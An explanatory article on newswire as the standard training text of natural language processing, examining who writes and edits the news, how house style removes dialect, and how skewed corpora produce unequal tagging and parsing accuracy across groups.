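# Newswire text as a source of demographic bias in language technology, and the case for broader training corpora

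## What newswire is and how it became standard training text

Newswire is text that professional journalists write and edit for publication by a newspaper or news agency. From around 1990 it was the main source of text for natural language processing, the branch of computing that builds programs to analyse and produce human language. Researchers labelled news articles by hand, trained programs on them, and tested the programs on more news articles. In the 2010s critics began to object that journalists are a small and unrepresentative group of writers, and that programs trained on their prose make more mistakes with other people's language. They argued that training text should therefore come from a wider range of people.

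### How a program learns from a corpus

A corpus is a collection of texts gathered for study or for training a system. To build the tools the critics had in mind, people first mark the right answers in the text. A learning program then works through the marked sentences and adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the marks as often as possible. It learns regularities of those particular sentences, for instance that a noun often follows "the" or that a capitalised word after "Mr." is probably a surname, without anyone writing rules of grammar for it. Researchers then test it on sentences they held back and count how often it is right.

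Three tasks come up repeatedly. Part-of-speech tagging labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Dependency parsing identifies which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, and how. Named entity recognition finds the names of people, places and organisations. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) illustrates named entity recognition with the sentence "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", which can also illustrate the other two tasks.

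| Word | Part of speech | Depends on | Kind of name |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.N. | proper noun | official | organisation |
| official | noun | Ekeus | |
| Ekeus | proper noun | heads, as its subject | person |
| heads | verb | nothing (the root of the sentence) | |
| for | preposition | Baghdad | |
| Baghdad | proper noun | heads | place |

The grammatical columns follow one common convention; in some treebanks, "Baghdad" depends on "for" instead. The difficult word is "heads", which could also be a plural noun. A program has to choose between the two readings using the neighbouring words and its training data. Headlines and news summaries often put a present-tense verb after a surname, so a program trained on news has plenty of evidence for the right answer, but it may have much less for a sentence from a text message.

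Tagging is usually scored by the percentage of words labelled correctly. For names, the score combines precision (the share of the program's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the real names it found), as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder included a simple baseline system, which recognised only names that had appeared in the training text with a single label. All sixteen competing systems beat it, and the best scored 88.76 out of 100 on English.

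### The main news corpora

The most influential news corpus is part of the Penn Treebank, which a team at the University of Pennsylvania built between 1989 and 1996. A treebank is a corpus in which people have marked the grammatical structure of every sentence. According to the catalogue entry for *Treebank-3* (Marcus, Santorini and colleagues, 1999), the news portion contains one million words from the Wall Street Journal of 1989. The team chose its 2,499 stories from a three-year archive of 98,732.

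*Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, 1993) describes how the Penn annotation was made. A program first guessed the tag of each word, and its later versions got 2 to 6 per cent of them wrong. A trained annotator then corrected the tags at more than 3,000 words an hour. Annotating sentence structure was slower, and at the average of 750 words an hour that Marcus used for planning, one pass over a million words takes more than 1,300 hours. Few research groups could repeat that work on texts of their own choosing, and a group that used the Penn annotation could compare its results with everybody else's. Adoption was quick. In September 1993, Marcus told the project's funders that about half the papers at that summer's workshop on large text corpora drew on the material.

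The German counterpart is TIGER. According to the University of Stuttgart's *TIGER Corpus* page, it contains about 900,000 words and punctuation marks in 50,000 sentences, all from 1990s issues of one daily newspaper, the Frankfurter Rundschau. The corpus's makers took whole articles from many subject areas to "cover a broader range of language variation" (*TIGER*, 2004). This widened the range of topics, but every article still came from the same newspaper.

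The CoNLL-2003 data, the source of the example sentence, came from a shared task, a competition in which every team gets the same training and test texts. The English training set holds 946 stories from the news agency Reuters. That set and a smaller one for fine-tuning cover ten days at the end of August 1996, and the 231 test stories date from that December. The German half comes from one week of the Frankfurter Rundschau in August 1992. Someone who trained a German parser and a German name-finder on these standard resources therefore relied on one newspaper for both.

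Much larger collections of news text supplemented these hand-marked sets. The CoNLL organisers also supplied 17 million words of unmarked Reuters text for teams that could use it. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *BLLIP 1987-89 WSJ Corpus Release 1* offers the whole three-year Wall Street Journal archive, about 30 million words, with tags and sentence structures assigned by a program. A system can learn many more words from such collections than from a hand-made treebank, but the words come from the same sort of writer.

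### Why researchers chose news

Newswire became standard training text mostly for practical reasons. Newspapers and agencies already held their text in digital form when most other writing existed only on paper. A publisher could license its whole archive in one agreement, and distributors such as the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies language data to researchers, could pass the text on under standard terms. News was also plentiful, with new articles arriving every day. Editors had already removed most misspellings and broken sentences, which made the text easier to annotate consistently and easier for a program to learn from.

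The funders of the research had their own interest in news, which was close to the foreign reports that a defence agency wanted machines to sift. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Army Research Office all supported the Penn Treebank, and General Electric provided seed money. The treebank includes some 112,000 words of stories about terrorist activities in South America, taken from the training texts of the third Message Understanding Conference, one of a series of competitions in extracting facts from reports. A DARPA speech project also recorded people reading the parsed Dow Jones stories aloud.

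Marcus did not present the result as a fair sample of English. A footnote distinguishes a corpus, which follows design principles, from a "collection", which may be "much more opportunistic in construction", and classifies the Penn raw material as a collection.

### The balanced alternatives

Some corpora were designed to sample many kinds of text. The Brown Corpus, which Henry Kučera and W. Nelson Francis compiled at Brown University in the 1960s, contains 500 samples of roughly 2,000 words each, all from works published in the United States in 1961. Its compilers decided in advance how many samples to take from each category. They allotted 88 to press reports, editorials and reviews, and the rest to religion, hobbies, popular lore, fiction and other kinds of prose. Researchers in Britain and Norway later built a matching corpus of British texts from the same year. The much larger British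 National Corpus of the 1990s applied the idea to about 100 million words, including transcribed conversation.

The British National Corpus had an access problem. *Exploiting Diversity for Natural Language Parsing*, a thesis from about 2000, *Exploiting Diversity for Natural Language Parsing*

 describes the corpus as a promising source of annotated text but adds that nobody outside the European Union could then obtain it.

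The Penn team also annotated the Brown corpus, so access cannot explain why newswire became the standard instead. By Marcus's totals for November 1992, the team had parsed 1.17 million words from Brown and 1.06 million from Dow Jones newswire. News dominated only the larger tagged portion, where it made up 63 per cent of 4.9 million words. For a short time, researchers had a balanced treebank and a news treebank of about equal size, in the same format and from the same supplier.

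The next releases probably settled the choice in favor of the Wall Street Journal. The Penn team adopted a richer style of annotation, which marks such things as the logical subject of a verb, and applied it to the Journal first. That annotation appeared in the release before Treebank-3, which lists the parsed Brown text as new material in 1999. By then a research community was used to training and testing on the newspaper.

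Brown survived mainly as a test of how badly a parser does on text unlike its training data. *A Survey of Syntactic-Semantic Parsing Based on Constituent and Dependency Structures* (2020) notes that parsing researchers use it most often for cross-domain experiments, as a sample of literature. ("Domain" is the field's loose term for a kind of text, and mixes topic, register, medium and author.) The practice continued after the technology changed. *Pushing the Limits of ChatGPT on NLP Tasks* (2023) still used the Wall Street Journal as the benchmark for tagging, and for one related task it used three sections of Brown as the "out-of-domain" data.

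### A historical coincidence?

Plank (2016) argues in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* that newswire's status as the standard is "mostly a historical coincidence", driven by which resources were available. She asks what would have happened if the field had begun in the last decade. Researchers might have taken Wikipedia or social media as the norm, and the compressed language of headlines would then seem deviant and in need of special treatment.

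Plank's word "coincidence" is a little strong, because clean editing and funders' wishes were real reasons to prefer news, and a balanced treebank was also available. But those reasons have nothing to do with how well journalists' prose represents everyone else's language, and the later criticism depends on that part of Plank's claim.

To show that the habit of using news text had spread beyond English, Plank charts the kinds of text in Universal Dependencies, an international project that publishes treebanks in a common format. The chart covers 39 languages in version 1.3, from 2016. News appears in the treebanks of 32 of them and is the only kind of text for seven of those, including Arabic, Hindi and Tamil. Chinese, Kazakh, English and four ancient languages have no news in their treebanks. The English data came mostly from the web.

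Universal Dependencies has since grown from 54 treebanks in 40 languages in version 1.3 to 339 in 186 languages in version 2.17, released in November 2025, according to its *Download UD treebanks* page. The current release, *Universal Dependencies 2.18* (Zeman, 2026), is dated 15 May and holds 2.34 million sentences. Many of the newer languages were added without any news text. For example, the project's descriptions list Akuntsú sentences from a grammar and from fieldwork, and a Bavarian treebank with fiction, wiki articles and commands for virtual assistants.

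Counting languages overstates the variety, however, because many of these treebanks are tiny. One Swiss German treebank has 100 sentences. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2021), in *How Universal is Genre in Universal Dependencies?*, estimated each genre's share of the sentences in version 2.8. News was by far the largest of 18 genres, and news and non-fiction together made up more than half of about 1.5 million sentences. The estimate is rough because only 8 per cent of sentences had their own genre label, and the rest had only the labels given to their whole treebank. If the project has kept those sentences, the two genres would still make up about a third of the current release even in the unlikely case that it has added no more of either.

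Researchers are still building new datasets from news. *The UD-NewsCrawl Treebank* (2025) presents a large new treebank built from news sites in Tagalog, a major language of the Philippines. Entertainment and health make up over 60 per cent of it, which the paper flags as a possible collection bias.

### The argument in four premises

The most complete case against newswire, in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing* (Hovy and Prabhumoye, 2021), rests on four premises.

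1. The authors of newswire are few, and they are alike in age, sex, education and class.
2. Systems trained on their text inherit their habits of language.
3. Other people get worse results from those systems.
4. Corpora from a broader range of people would narrow the difference.

"Bias" in this argument means unequal accuracy. A tagger that mislabels more words in one group's sentences than in another's is biased in this sense. Hovy and Prabhumoye list the spread of harmful stereotypes as a separate problem, and a system can have either fault without the other. The alleged cause of unequal accuracy is selection bias, a mismatch between the people whose text was used for training and the people the system serves. Søgaard, Plank and Hovy (2014), in *Selection Bias, Label Bias, and Bias in Ground Truth*, compare it to predicting an election from a survey of Xbox players.

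They also report that taggers of the time got 97 or 98 words in 100 right on English newswire and about 80 in 100 on Twitter. Parsers attached 9 words in 10 correctly on newswire and 6 or 7 in 10 in tweets. These figures are not enough to establish the third premise, because tweets differ from newspaper articles in length, spelling and purpose as well as in who wrote them. Establishing it requires a performance gap in the strict sense, meaning a difference in accuracy between two groups' language, measured on the same kind of text.

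Plank, one of the critics, doubts the fourth premise. Annotating more data is a naïve solution on its own, Plank argues, because no one could annotate every combination of language and kind of text, and because the way people communicate keeps changing while the annotators work.

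## Who writes and edits the news

The first premise of the case against newswire is that its writers are few and alike in age, sex, education and class. But editors change what those writers submit to fit the publication's rules, so a newspaper could hire people from every background and still print only one kind of English. The premise therefore needs evidence about editing as well as staff.

### The authors of the treebanks

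Eisenstein (2013), in *What to do about bad language on the internet*, calls it "an uncomfortable fact" that working-age white men wrote and edited most of the text in many of the field's main corpora. The evidence is a long-running survey of American newsrooms. Members of minorities held 7.5 per cent of print journalism jobs in 1989, the year of the Wall Street Journal articles in the Penn Treebank. At the 1990 census they made up about a quarter of the US population. The survey did not count women until a decade later, when they held 37 per cent of the jobs. (Eisenstein dates that count to 1999. The American Press Institute's *From ASNE to API*, a history of the survey, gives 36.9 per cent for 1998.)

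These figures describe a whole industry, and the Journal's own staff may have differed from it. The bylines in the treebank are more direct evidence. In *Women’s Syntactic Resilience and Men’s Grammatical Luck*, Garimella, Banea and colleagues looked up all 2,499 articles in a newspaper database. They found 1,814, of which 1,006 had a real author's name. They assigned each author a gender based on first name, using a list drawn from Facebook profiles and US government baby-name records. Where the two sources disagreed, they searched for the name online. After they dropped five articles whose authors gave only an initial and 115 with joint authors, 886 articles remained, by 96 women and 283 men.

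The count supports the claim that the writers were few and, at least by sex, alike. Those 886 articles contain about 637,000 words and punctuation marks, so 379 people wrote more than half of the news text used to train a generation of English parsers. Women wrote 7,282 of the sentences and men wrote 19,400, a 27 per cent share for women.

The 886 articles are only 35 per cent of the total, though, and the gender ratio could be different among the unsigned and jointly written ones. Matching names to genders also puts everyone into one of two categories, so it cannot identify non-binary authors, and it mislabels anyone whose first name is more common for the other sex. First names don't indicate an author's class or schooling, and they are a poor guide to age or race. Bylines also leave out the editors who reworked the stories.

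Go and Falenska (2024), in *Is there Gender Bias in Dependency Parsing?*, used the same byline data but could not reproduce the parsing experiments that Garimella and colleagues ran on these articles. They also give figures for TIGER, the German treebank, for which an earlier project had identified each author's gender from the grammatical marking on the name. Men wrote 15,184 of the sentences with a known author and women wrote 3,550, or 19 per cent. Together these make up a little over a third of TIGER's 50,000 sentences. Go and Falenska acknowledge that their labels, too, leave out non-binary people.

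### What surveys of journalists show

There are no byline data for age, education or class, and the best substitute is a survey of the profession. Most of the good surveys are recent, so they give direct evidence about the people who write the news that enters corpora now, but only indirect evidence about those who wrote it in 1989.

According to the American Press Institute, people of colour held 11.4 per cent of newsroom jobs in the United States in 1997 and 21.9 per cent in 2019. Women held 41.8 per cent in 2019. The editors' society that founded the survey behind these figures had wanted newsrooms to match the population by 2000, and later moved the target to 2025. Newsrooms were still far from that target in 2019, when about 40 per cent of Americans belonged to a minority. Even the 2019 figures may overstate the industry's diversity, because newsrooms chose whether to answer. So many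 stopped answering that the organisers paused the survey in 2020, and an attempt to revive it in 2022 drew few responses. In a survey of journalists by the Pew Research Center (2022), two-thirds said that their outlet had enough gender diversity, but only about a third said so of race and ethnicity.

Education sets American journalists apart much more sharply. *The American Journalist Under Attack* (Willnat, Weaver and Wilhoit, 2026) draws on a 2022 survey, the latest in a series that began in 1971. In 2022, 96.4 per cent of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, up from 58.2 per cent in 1971. These figures come from *Only 3.4 Percent of American Journalists Are Republicans*, an article about the survey on The Western Journal, a partisan news site. Since the share rose in every round, a clear majority of American journalists must already have been graduates when the Wall Street Journal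 printed the treebank's articles.

*Diversity in Journalism* (Spilsbury, 2025) uses the official Labour Force Survey for 2024 to compare journalists with all workers in Britain.

| Share of each group, UK, 2024 | Journalists | All in work |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53% | 49% |
| Under 30 | 12% | 22% |
| 50 and over | 39% | 33% |
| White | 86% | 83% |
| Qualified beyond school-leaving level | 93% | 51% |
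| Parent in a higher-level occupation | 61% | 43% |
| Parent in a lower-level occupation | 7% | 20% |

The gaps for sex and ethnicity are small, and Spilsbury warns that estimates from a sample of journalists this size can vary by a few points by chance. But the differences in education and family background are too large for sampling error to explain. The figures also cover people in broadcasting and public relations.

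Thurman, Henkel and colleagues (2025), in *UK Journalists in the 2020s*, found much the same in a separate survey of 1,130 journalists in late 2023. Of these, 91 per cent had a degree, 71 per cent had a parent in one of the three most privileged types of occupation, and 12 per cent grew up in a working-class household. Ninety per cent were white, compared with 82 per cent in the national censuses, a wider gap than Spilsbury found. Journalists from privileged homes were also more likely to work for national media, the kind of outlet that corpus builders have usually chosen.

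The premise that news writers are older than the public is weaker worldwide than in Britain. The median British journalist was 45, three years older than the median worker. Thurman and colleagues note that the United States and the rest of Europe are similar, but that journalists' median age worldwide is below 40, and often below that of the working population. A corpus of news from many countries would therefore not necessarily have older authors than the public.

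The Canadian Association of Journalists (2025) collected data on 5,662 journalists in 325 of the 900 newsrooms it invited. Just over half were women and 74.9 per cent were white. Among full-time staff below supervisor level, most racial groups were close to their share in the census, but white and mixed-race people were overrepresented and Asian people were underrepresented. News agencies may be less racially diverse than the average newsroom. Nieman Lab reported that in the survey's first round, in 2021, 87.3 per cent of staff at the Canadian Press, the national agency, were white, compared with 73.2 per cent of Canadians.

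The people who approve copy are a less diverse group than those who write it. The Canadian supervisors were 83.7 per cent white. In Britain, by Spilsbury's figures, women are 55 per cent of reporters but 47 per cent of editors, and 36 per cent of reporters are over 50, compared with 46 per cent of editors. In the 2019 American survey, people of colour held 18.8 per cent of newsroom management jobs, three percentage points below their share of all newsroom jobs.

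The description "alike in age, sex, education and class" is thus only partly accurate. Journalists are alike in education and class wherever anyone has measured them. The two treebanks' authors are also alike in sex, but British and Canadian journalists no longer are, since women make up half or slightly more of the profession in those countries.

### House style and copy-editing

Before printing a story, a publication edits the reporter's draft to fit its house style, a set of rules on spelling, punctuation, abbreviations, titles, numbers and preferred words, which it usually keeps in a written guide. Many American newspapers start from the Associated Press Stylebook and add their own rules. An editor typically checks the story's structure first and cuts it to length. A copy editor then goes through it line by line, correcting grammar and spelling and changing whatever departs from the guide.

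The first sentence of the treebank's news section, which begins "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board", shows the results. The age follows the full name and is set off by commas. Later in the sentence, the month is abbreviated to "Nov.", and the date has no "on" before it. The next sentence calls him "Mr. Vinken", because the Journal then used a courtesy title after the first mention. None of this reflects the reporter's age, sex or home town. A program trained on the treebank processes these patterns thousands of times, whoever wrote the articles.

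Editing also lets a few people at each paper impose the same language preferences on everyone else's sentences. In 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 11,889 American journalists for their job titles, allowing up to three each. Reporter, columnist, writer or correspondent was given by 63 per cent, news editor by 17 per cent, and copy editor or line editor by only 6 per cent.

Dialect is how language varies with a person's community, while register is how it varies with the occasion, such as a news report or a text message. The two interact because people tend to hold back dialect forms on formal occasions, which Eisenstein calls a robust finding of research on language and society. Some people in Pittsburgh say "yinz" to a group, but few would write it in a financial report. Nearly every American knows the word "ain't", yet Eisenstein reports that it does not occur in the Penn Treebank, and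 adds that the Journal probably could not have printed it except in quotation.

Reporters leave out much of their dialect before an editor sees the draft. People without editors show the same restraint. Eisenstein cites one study that found students drew on formal and informal language at will in instant messages, and another that found no significant difference in literacy between people who used non-standard words in text messages and people who did not. Conversely, one of Eisenstein's examples of "bad language" comes from Charles Grassley, a white male US senator, whose tweet about a farm fire includes the words "Thank God for good naber He help get undr control". A corpus of tweets by people like Grassley would have the demographic profile that critics object to in newswire, but its language would still be very different from the Journal's.

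Eisenstein's case for the effect of editing is indirect, resting on general findings about formal language and on the absence of one word. A direct test would compare the number of dialect forms in reporters' drafts and in the printed versions. It could also distinguish the forms editors remove from those reporters never write.

### Readers are not writers

Some of the best-known evidence in this debate concerns newspapers' readers rather than their reporters or editors. Hovy and Søgaard (2015), in *Tagging Performance Correlates with Author Age*, asked whether taggers trained on the Journal and the Frankfurter Rundschau would favour older people. They suspected this because the papers' average readers were 55 and 47 years old, respectively. They describe newswire as "written by and for particular people", and point out that newspaper readers are generally older, richer and better educated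 than the public.

The ages of a newspaper's readers are evidence of whom it is written for. Journalists presumably adjust their vocabulary and tone to the audience they expect, so a paper with middle-aged readers may well sound middle-aged. But a reporter of 28 can write for readers of 55, and the readers' average age does not reveal how many such reporters a paper employs. Hovy and Søgaard also give the reader ages in the present tense, but describe the annotated articles as more than 20 years old. The Journal's readers in 1989 may have had a different average age.

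Hovy and Søgaard also mention an explanation that doesn't depend on the ages of readers or writers. According to a textbook they cite, people between about 30 and 55 use the most standard language, because their workplaces expect it of them. Newswire is also standard language written at work, so it could resemble the everyday writing of middle-aged people even if every reporter were 25. Finding out whether taggers do work better for older people requires testing the taggers on writing by older people.

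### A newsroom that mirrors the population

A thought experiment helps separate the effects of hiring from those of editing. Suppose a newspaper replaces its staff with people who match the country's population in age, sex, race, class, region and schooling. It keeps its style guide and copy desk, and trains the new reporters to use them. Researchers then build a treebank from its articles.

Take a reporter who would say to a friend, "They ain't told us nothing about the plant." In the paper, the same information becomes "Workers said the company had not told them about plans for the plant." The dialect forms have gone, and a program that learns from the printed sentence gains no practice with the spoken one. The number of examples of a dialect form that reach the corpus is roughly a product:

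sentences in the corpus × share written by speakers of the dialect × rate at which they use the form in drafts × share of uses that survive editing

A hypothetical example shows how hiring and editing affect the number of times a dialect form appears in print. In a corpus of 50,000 sentences, speakers of the dialect write 2 per cent, or 1,000 sentences. They use the form in one draft sentence out of 50, or 20 times in all, and editors let through 2 per cent of the uses, so the expected number in print is 0.4. If a new hiring policy raises the speakers' share of the sentences to 10 per cent, the expected number rises fivefold to 2, which is still almost nothing to learn from. If the newspaper instead kept its old staff and stopped removing the form, all 20 uses would appear. With both changes, there would be 100.

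The real effect of hiring on dialect could be even smaller, because reporters who know the style guide will leave words like "ain't" out of their drafts, which lowers the rate of dialect before editing begins.

Hiring would matter much more for features that no style guide regulates. The new staff would probably choose different subjects and interview different people, which would bring other names and places into the text and should help named entity recognition. Style guides also leave some grammatical choices open. Garimella and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which women used more clauses of cause, condition and purpose (with words such as "because" and "if"), while men used more clauses of concession (with "although" and "whereas"). All of these are standard English, and a copy editor has no general reason to change one into another. If such differences are real and persist in professional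 writing, a change of staff would bring them into the corpus.

Garimella and colleagues nevertheless expect gender differences to be smaller in the Journal than elsewhere because its prose is "highly formal and scripted", which fits the thought experiment. Critics concerned about differences between men's and women's grammar have some reason to look at bylines, but those concerned about dialect should look first at the style guide.

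### Quotations, letters and smaller newspapers

Defenders of newswire can reply that newspapers also quote people from outside the profession and print readers' letters. They can add that thousands of local papers, and papers by and for minorities, have quite different staffs from the Journal's.

Quotation is the most serious of these exceptions, since it is the one place where Eisenstein thinks the Journal could have printed "ain't". But reporters decide whom to quote and which sentence to use, and a financial newspaper has particular reason to quote executives, analysts and officials. Papers also commonly standardize the spelling of speech, printing "gonna" as "going to". Hovy and Søgaard note that the Penn Treebank does include some letters, essays and corrections, but that the vast majority of its articles are news pieces. Editors also choose which letters to print and usually edit them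 to some extent.

Smaller papers do not always have a more representative staff. Nieman Lab's report on the first Canadian survey gave the example of Metroland Toronto, a local publisher whose staff were 93.3 per cent white in a city that was 48.3 per cent white. This gap is far wider than at the national news agency. The type of outlet may matter more than its size. In the American survey of 2017, people of colour held 24.3 per cent of jobs in online-only newsrooms and about 16 per cent in those that also had a print edition, according to the American Press Institute.

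Newspapers with a different staff and audience may also keep the formal register. *The Madison Times*, a community newspaper with the motto "The Paper That's More Than Black and White", covered the shortage of Black reporters in *Pew Finds Just 6% of Journalists are Black as Crisis Grows* (2025). The headline uses the same clipped present tense as other American newspapers. A single headline is weak evidence, but it is consistent with journalists learning the conventions of news writing as they learn the job.

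The defence holds against a claim about all news, because some community papers print columns in local dialect and a corpus builder could look for them. The builders of the standard corpora instead chose large publications that edit closely for a wide readership.

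## How a narrow set of authors becomes a performance gap

A corpus written by a few similar people does harm only if programs trained on it work worse on other people's language. A narrow set of authors can lead to such a gap but is not enough to cause it, and other features of newswire can cause one too.

### Training for the lowest average error

Training aims for as few mistakes as possible over the whole training text. (In practice it minimises a smoother penalty that stands in for the number of mistakes.) If several groups of people wrote the text, the overall error rate is a weighted average of the rates for each group:

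R(f) = Σ w_g R_g(f)

Here f is the program, R_g(f) is its error rate on the language of group g, and w_g is that group's share of the training text. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the error for a whole population in the same way, with shares of the population as the weights. In newswire, a group's share of the text can differ greatly from its share of the population. Once the program is in use, its average error depends on u_g, group g's share of the text users give it, and training did not account for those shares.

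In an example with invented numbers, group A wrote 95 per cent of the training corpus and group B wrote 5 per cent. Training could produce either of two programs, and whichever it produces will process text that comes 60 per cent from A and 40 per cent from B.

| | Error on A's text | Error on B's text | Average in training (95/5) | Average in use (60/40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 3% | 20% | 3.85% | 9.8% |
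| Program 2 | 4% | 10% | 4.3% | 6.4% |

Training produces Program 1, although Program 2 would make about a third fewer mistakes in use. Program 2 raises group A's error rate by one percentage point and lowers group B's by ten, but in training each point for A counts nineteen times as much as each point for B. Training would produce Program 2 if B wrote more than one eleventh (about 9 per cent) of the corpus.

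*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) illustrates how a small group can even lose out completely. A program must choose one number for everybody. The right answer is close to −1 for 90 per cent of people and close to 1 for the other 10 per cent, and the penalty is the distance from the right answer. Choosing 0 would treat both groups alike, but the lowest average penalty is at about −1, because any step from there towards the minority's answer adds nine times as much total penalty for the majority as it removes for the minority.

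Hashimoto and colleagues also simulate a service that retrains on its users' data and loses users in proportion to its mistakes. Two groups of users start out equal in size, and the service is similarly accurate for both. Chance differences then grow until, after 500 rounds, one group has almost vanished from the data. The same could happen to the data behind a phone keyboard that learns from its users, though not to a fixed corpus like the Penn Treebank.

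### Selection bias and unequal error

In *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019) offer definitions that fit the two-program example. They write selection bias as Q(A_s) ≁ P(A_t), meaning that an attribute A, such as age, is distributed differently in the source population s (the training text's authors) and the target population t (the system's users). An error disparity, Q(ε|A_i) ≁ Q(ε|A_j), exists when errors ε are distributed differently for people with different values of the attribute. In the example, selection bias is the mismatch between 95/5 and 60/40, and the error disparity is the difference between 3 and 20 per cent.

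Both definitions depend on what the system is used for. For example, a tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal has almost no selection bias if it is used only to tag the rest of the Journal's archive.

Selection bias and unequal error can also occur separately. If group B supplied only 5 per cent of the text in use, there would be no selection bias, but training would still end in Program 1 and B's error rate would still be 20 per cent. Rolf and colleagues prove that, if all groups are equally hard to learn, average error is lowest when small groups supply more of the training data than their share of the population. By their formula, a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population should supply about 19 per cent of the training data, assuming that the part of a group's error that depends on its own data halves whenever that data doubles.

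Shah and colleagues list causes of unequal error other than selection bias. The most relevant to tagging is label bias, in which human annotators assign wrong labels. They cite Sap and colleagues, who found that people labelling hate speech made more mistakes on posts by Black authors. Annotators who do not know a dialect could likewise mark its grammar wrongly in a treebank, even if speakers of that dialect wrote half the sentences.

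The definition of selection bias is based on who wrote the text, which is a weakness when it is applied to newswire. By this definition, the imagined newspaper with a representative staff would have no selection bias, even if its copy desk edited out every group's dialect but one. For questions about dialect, it makes more sense to define w_g as the share of sentences that contain the group's usage than as the share its members wrote. Shah and colleagues describe a "Wall Street Journal effect", in which taggers and parsers are most accurate on the language of middle-aged white men because such men wrote most of the Journal, but this explanation leaves out the Journal's editing.

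### Missing words

Giving a group's language little weight in training allows a program to do badly on it, but does not by itself cause poor performance. If one program could handle both groups' language well, it would have the lowest average error whatever each group's share of the training text.

In some experiments a group's share of the training data hardly matters. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, retrained image and text classifiers on datasets of a fixed size, raising one group's share from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. A classifier of chest X-rays was as accurate on older patients when retrained on none of them as when retrained only on them. But a classifier of skin lesions was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source if it had not been retrained on any. Alloula, Jones and colleagues propose that a group's share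 matters to the extent that the model already represents the groups differently internally. Neither a group's scarcity in the original training data nor poor initial accuracy reliably predicted the effect. Only one of the four datasets was text, and all the models had some earlier training, so the results are only a loose guide to a tagger trained solely on the Journal.

One reason a program that does well on group A's language does worse on group B's is that B uses words or constructions that are missing from the training text. An example is "finna", which Eisenstein explains as a written form of "fixing to", meaning "about to". If group B uses it once in 20,000 words, it should occur two or three times in a million-word corpus of which B wrote 5 per cent. If B wrote none of the corpus, the word would not occur at all, and a tagger would have to guess from the spelling and the neighbouring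 words.

Such guesses can produce a performance gap without any conflict between the groups. Suppose that a tagger labels 97 per cent of known words correctly but only 60 per cent of unknown ones, and that 3 per cent of A's words and 15 per cent of B's are unknown. Its error rate is then:

- for A: 0.97 × 3% + 0.03 × 40% = 4.1%
- for B: 0.85 × 3% + 0.15 × 40% = 8.6%

More data corrects this kind of error even if the shares stay the same, because the correction depends on how much text B wrote. In a corpus ten times as large, with B's share still at 5 per cent, "finna" should occur about 25 times, which is enough to learn from. Giving B's sentences more weight in training cannot supply a word that none of them contains.

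Rolf and colleagues propose a general formula for a group's error that behaves in this way:

error for group g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

The first term shrinks as the group's own data, n_g, grows. The second shrinks as the total amount of data, n, grows, because much of what a program learns from one group is useful for others. The last term, δ_g, is the error that no amount of data removes. When they fitted the formula to online book reviews, with history and fantasy as the two groups, each genre's reviews helped with both genres. For language, the first term would cover words such as "finna", and the second would cover the grammar that all speakers of English share.

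### Familiar words with a different analysis

Another kind of error involves words that are common in the training text. In standard English, "done" is usually a main verb, as in "I have done the work". In African-American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many but not all African Americans use, "done" can also come before another verb to mark a completed action, as in "I done laughed". Here "laughed" is the main verb, and "done" depends on it. A parser trained on the Journal has learned about "done" from sentences that use it in the standard way.

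Suppose that a corpus contains 1,000 uses of "done". Group A wrote 950 of them, all as the main verb, and group B wrote 50, all in the AAE construction. (In reality, speakers of AAE use both.) A program that looks only at the word makes the fewest mistakes by always choosing the main-verb analysis. It is wrong 5 per cent of the time overall, but never for group A and always for group B. The best rule would be the same in a corpus ten times as large with the same proportions. Raising group B's share to 40 per cent would not change it either. Above 50 per cent, the rule would switch, and all the errors would be for group A.

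The program can solve this by using a clue that distinguishes the two varieties. In this example the next word is enough, because "done laughed" and "done the work" look different, and most taggers consider neighbouring words. A program that can use the clue needs only enough examples of both patterns, and then more data helps again. But some sentences contain no such clue. In AAE, "She been married", with stress on "been", means that she has long been married and still is. Writing usually doesn't show the stress, so a reader used to standard English may take the sentence to mean that she was once married.

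Unconventional spelling creates the same problem. When someone writes "wit" for "with", a program trained on news may treat it as the noun. Eisenstein checked 100 randomly chosen messages that contained "wit" and found only one in which it had its dictionary meaning.

Information about the author might help when a sentence is ambiguous on its own. Hovy (2015), in *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, used data from five countries to compare classifiers trained on customer reviews by both men and women with separate classifiers for each gender. Knowing the author's gender improved the average score by less than half a point on each of three tasks: judging whether a review was positive, identifying its topic and guessing the author's age group. These tasks may depend less on grammar than parsing does, and the result doesn't show how much a parser would gain from knowing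 that a writer speaks AAE.

Some evidence suggests that unknown words do not fully explain errors in practice. Plank took a tagger trained on the Journal and tested it on reviews by people under 35 and people over 45. The younger group's reviews had slightly fewer unknown words (20 per cent, against 22), but the tagger was less accurate on them (86.5 per cent, against 87.7).

### What newswire bundles together

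A text that differs from the training corpus in any way can contain words that the corpus lacks or use known words in unfamiliar ways. The news text in the Penn Treebank differs from a sample of tweets in at least five respects.

| | News text in the Penn Treebank | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Author | a small group of journalists, mostly men | anyone with an account |
| Register | formal reports for strangers | anything from chat between friends to official statements |
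| Editing | house style and a copy desk | usually none |
| Topic | largely business | anything |
| Date | 1989 | 2010, for one much-used sample |

Plank describes a dataset D as a sample of texts X and their labels Y, drawn from a distribution that depends on a set of factors V, or D ~ P(X,Y|V). These factors include language or dialect, topic, genre, and the author's age, gender and personality. Plank calls all their possible combinations the "variety space" and treats a domain as a region within it. No one knows how many dimensions the space has or what they all are. Changing from newswire to tweets changes many of the factors at once, so a difference in accuracy between the two cannot be attributed to any one of them.

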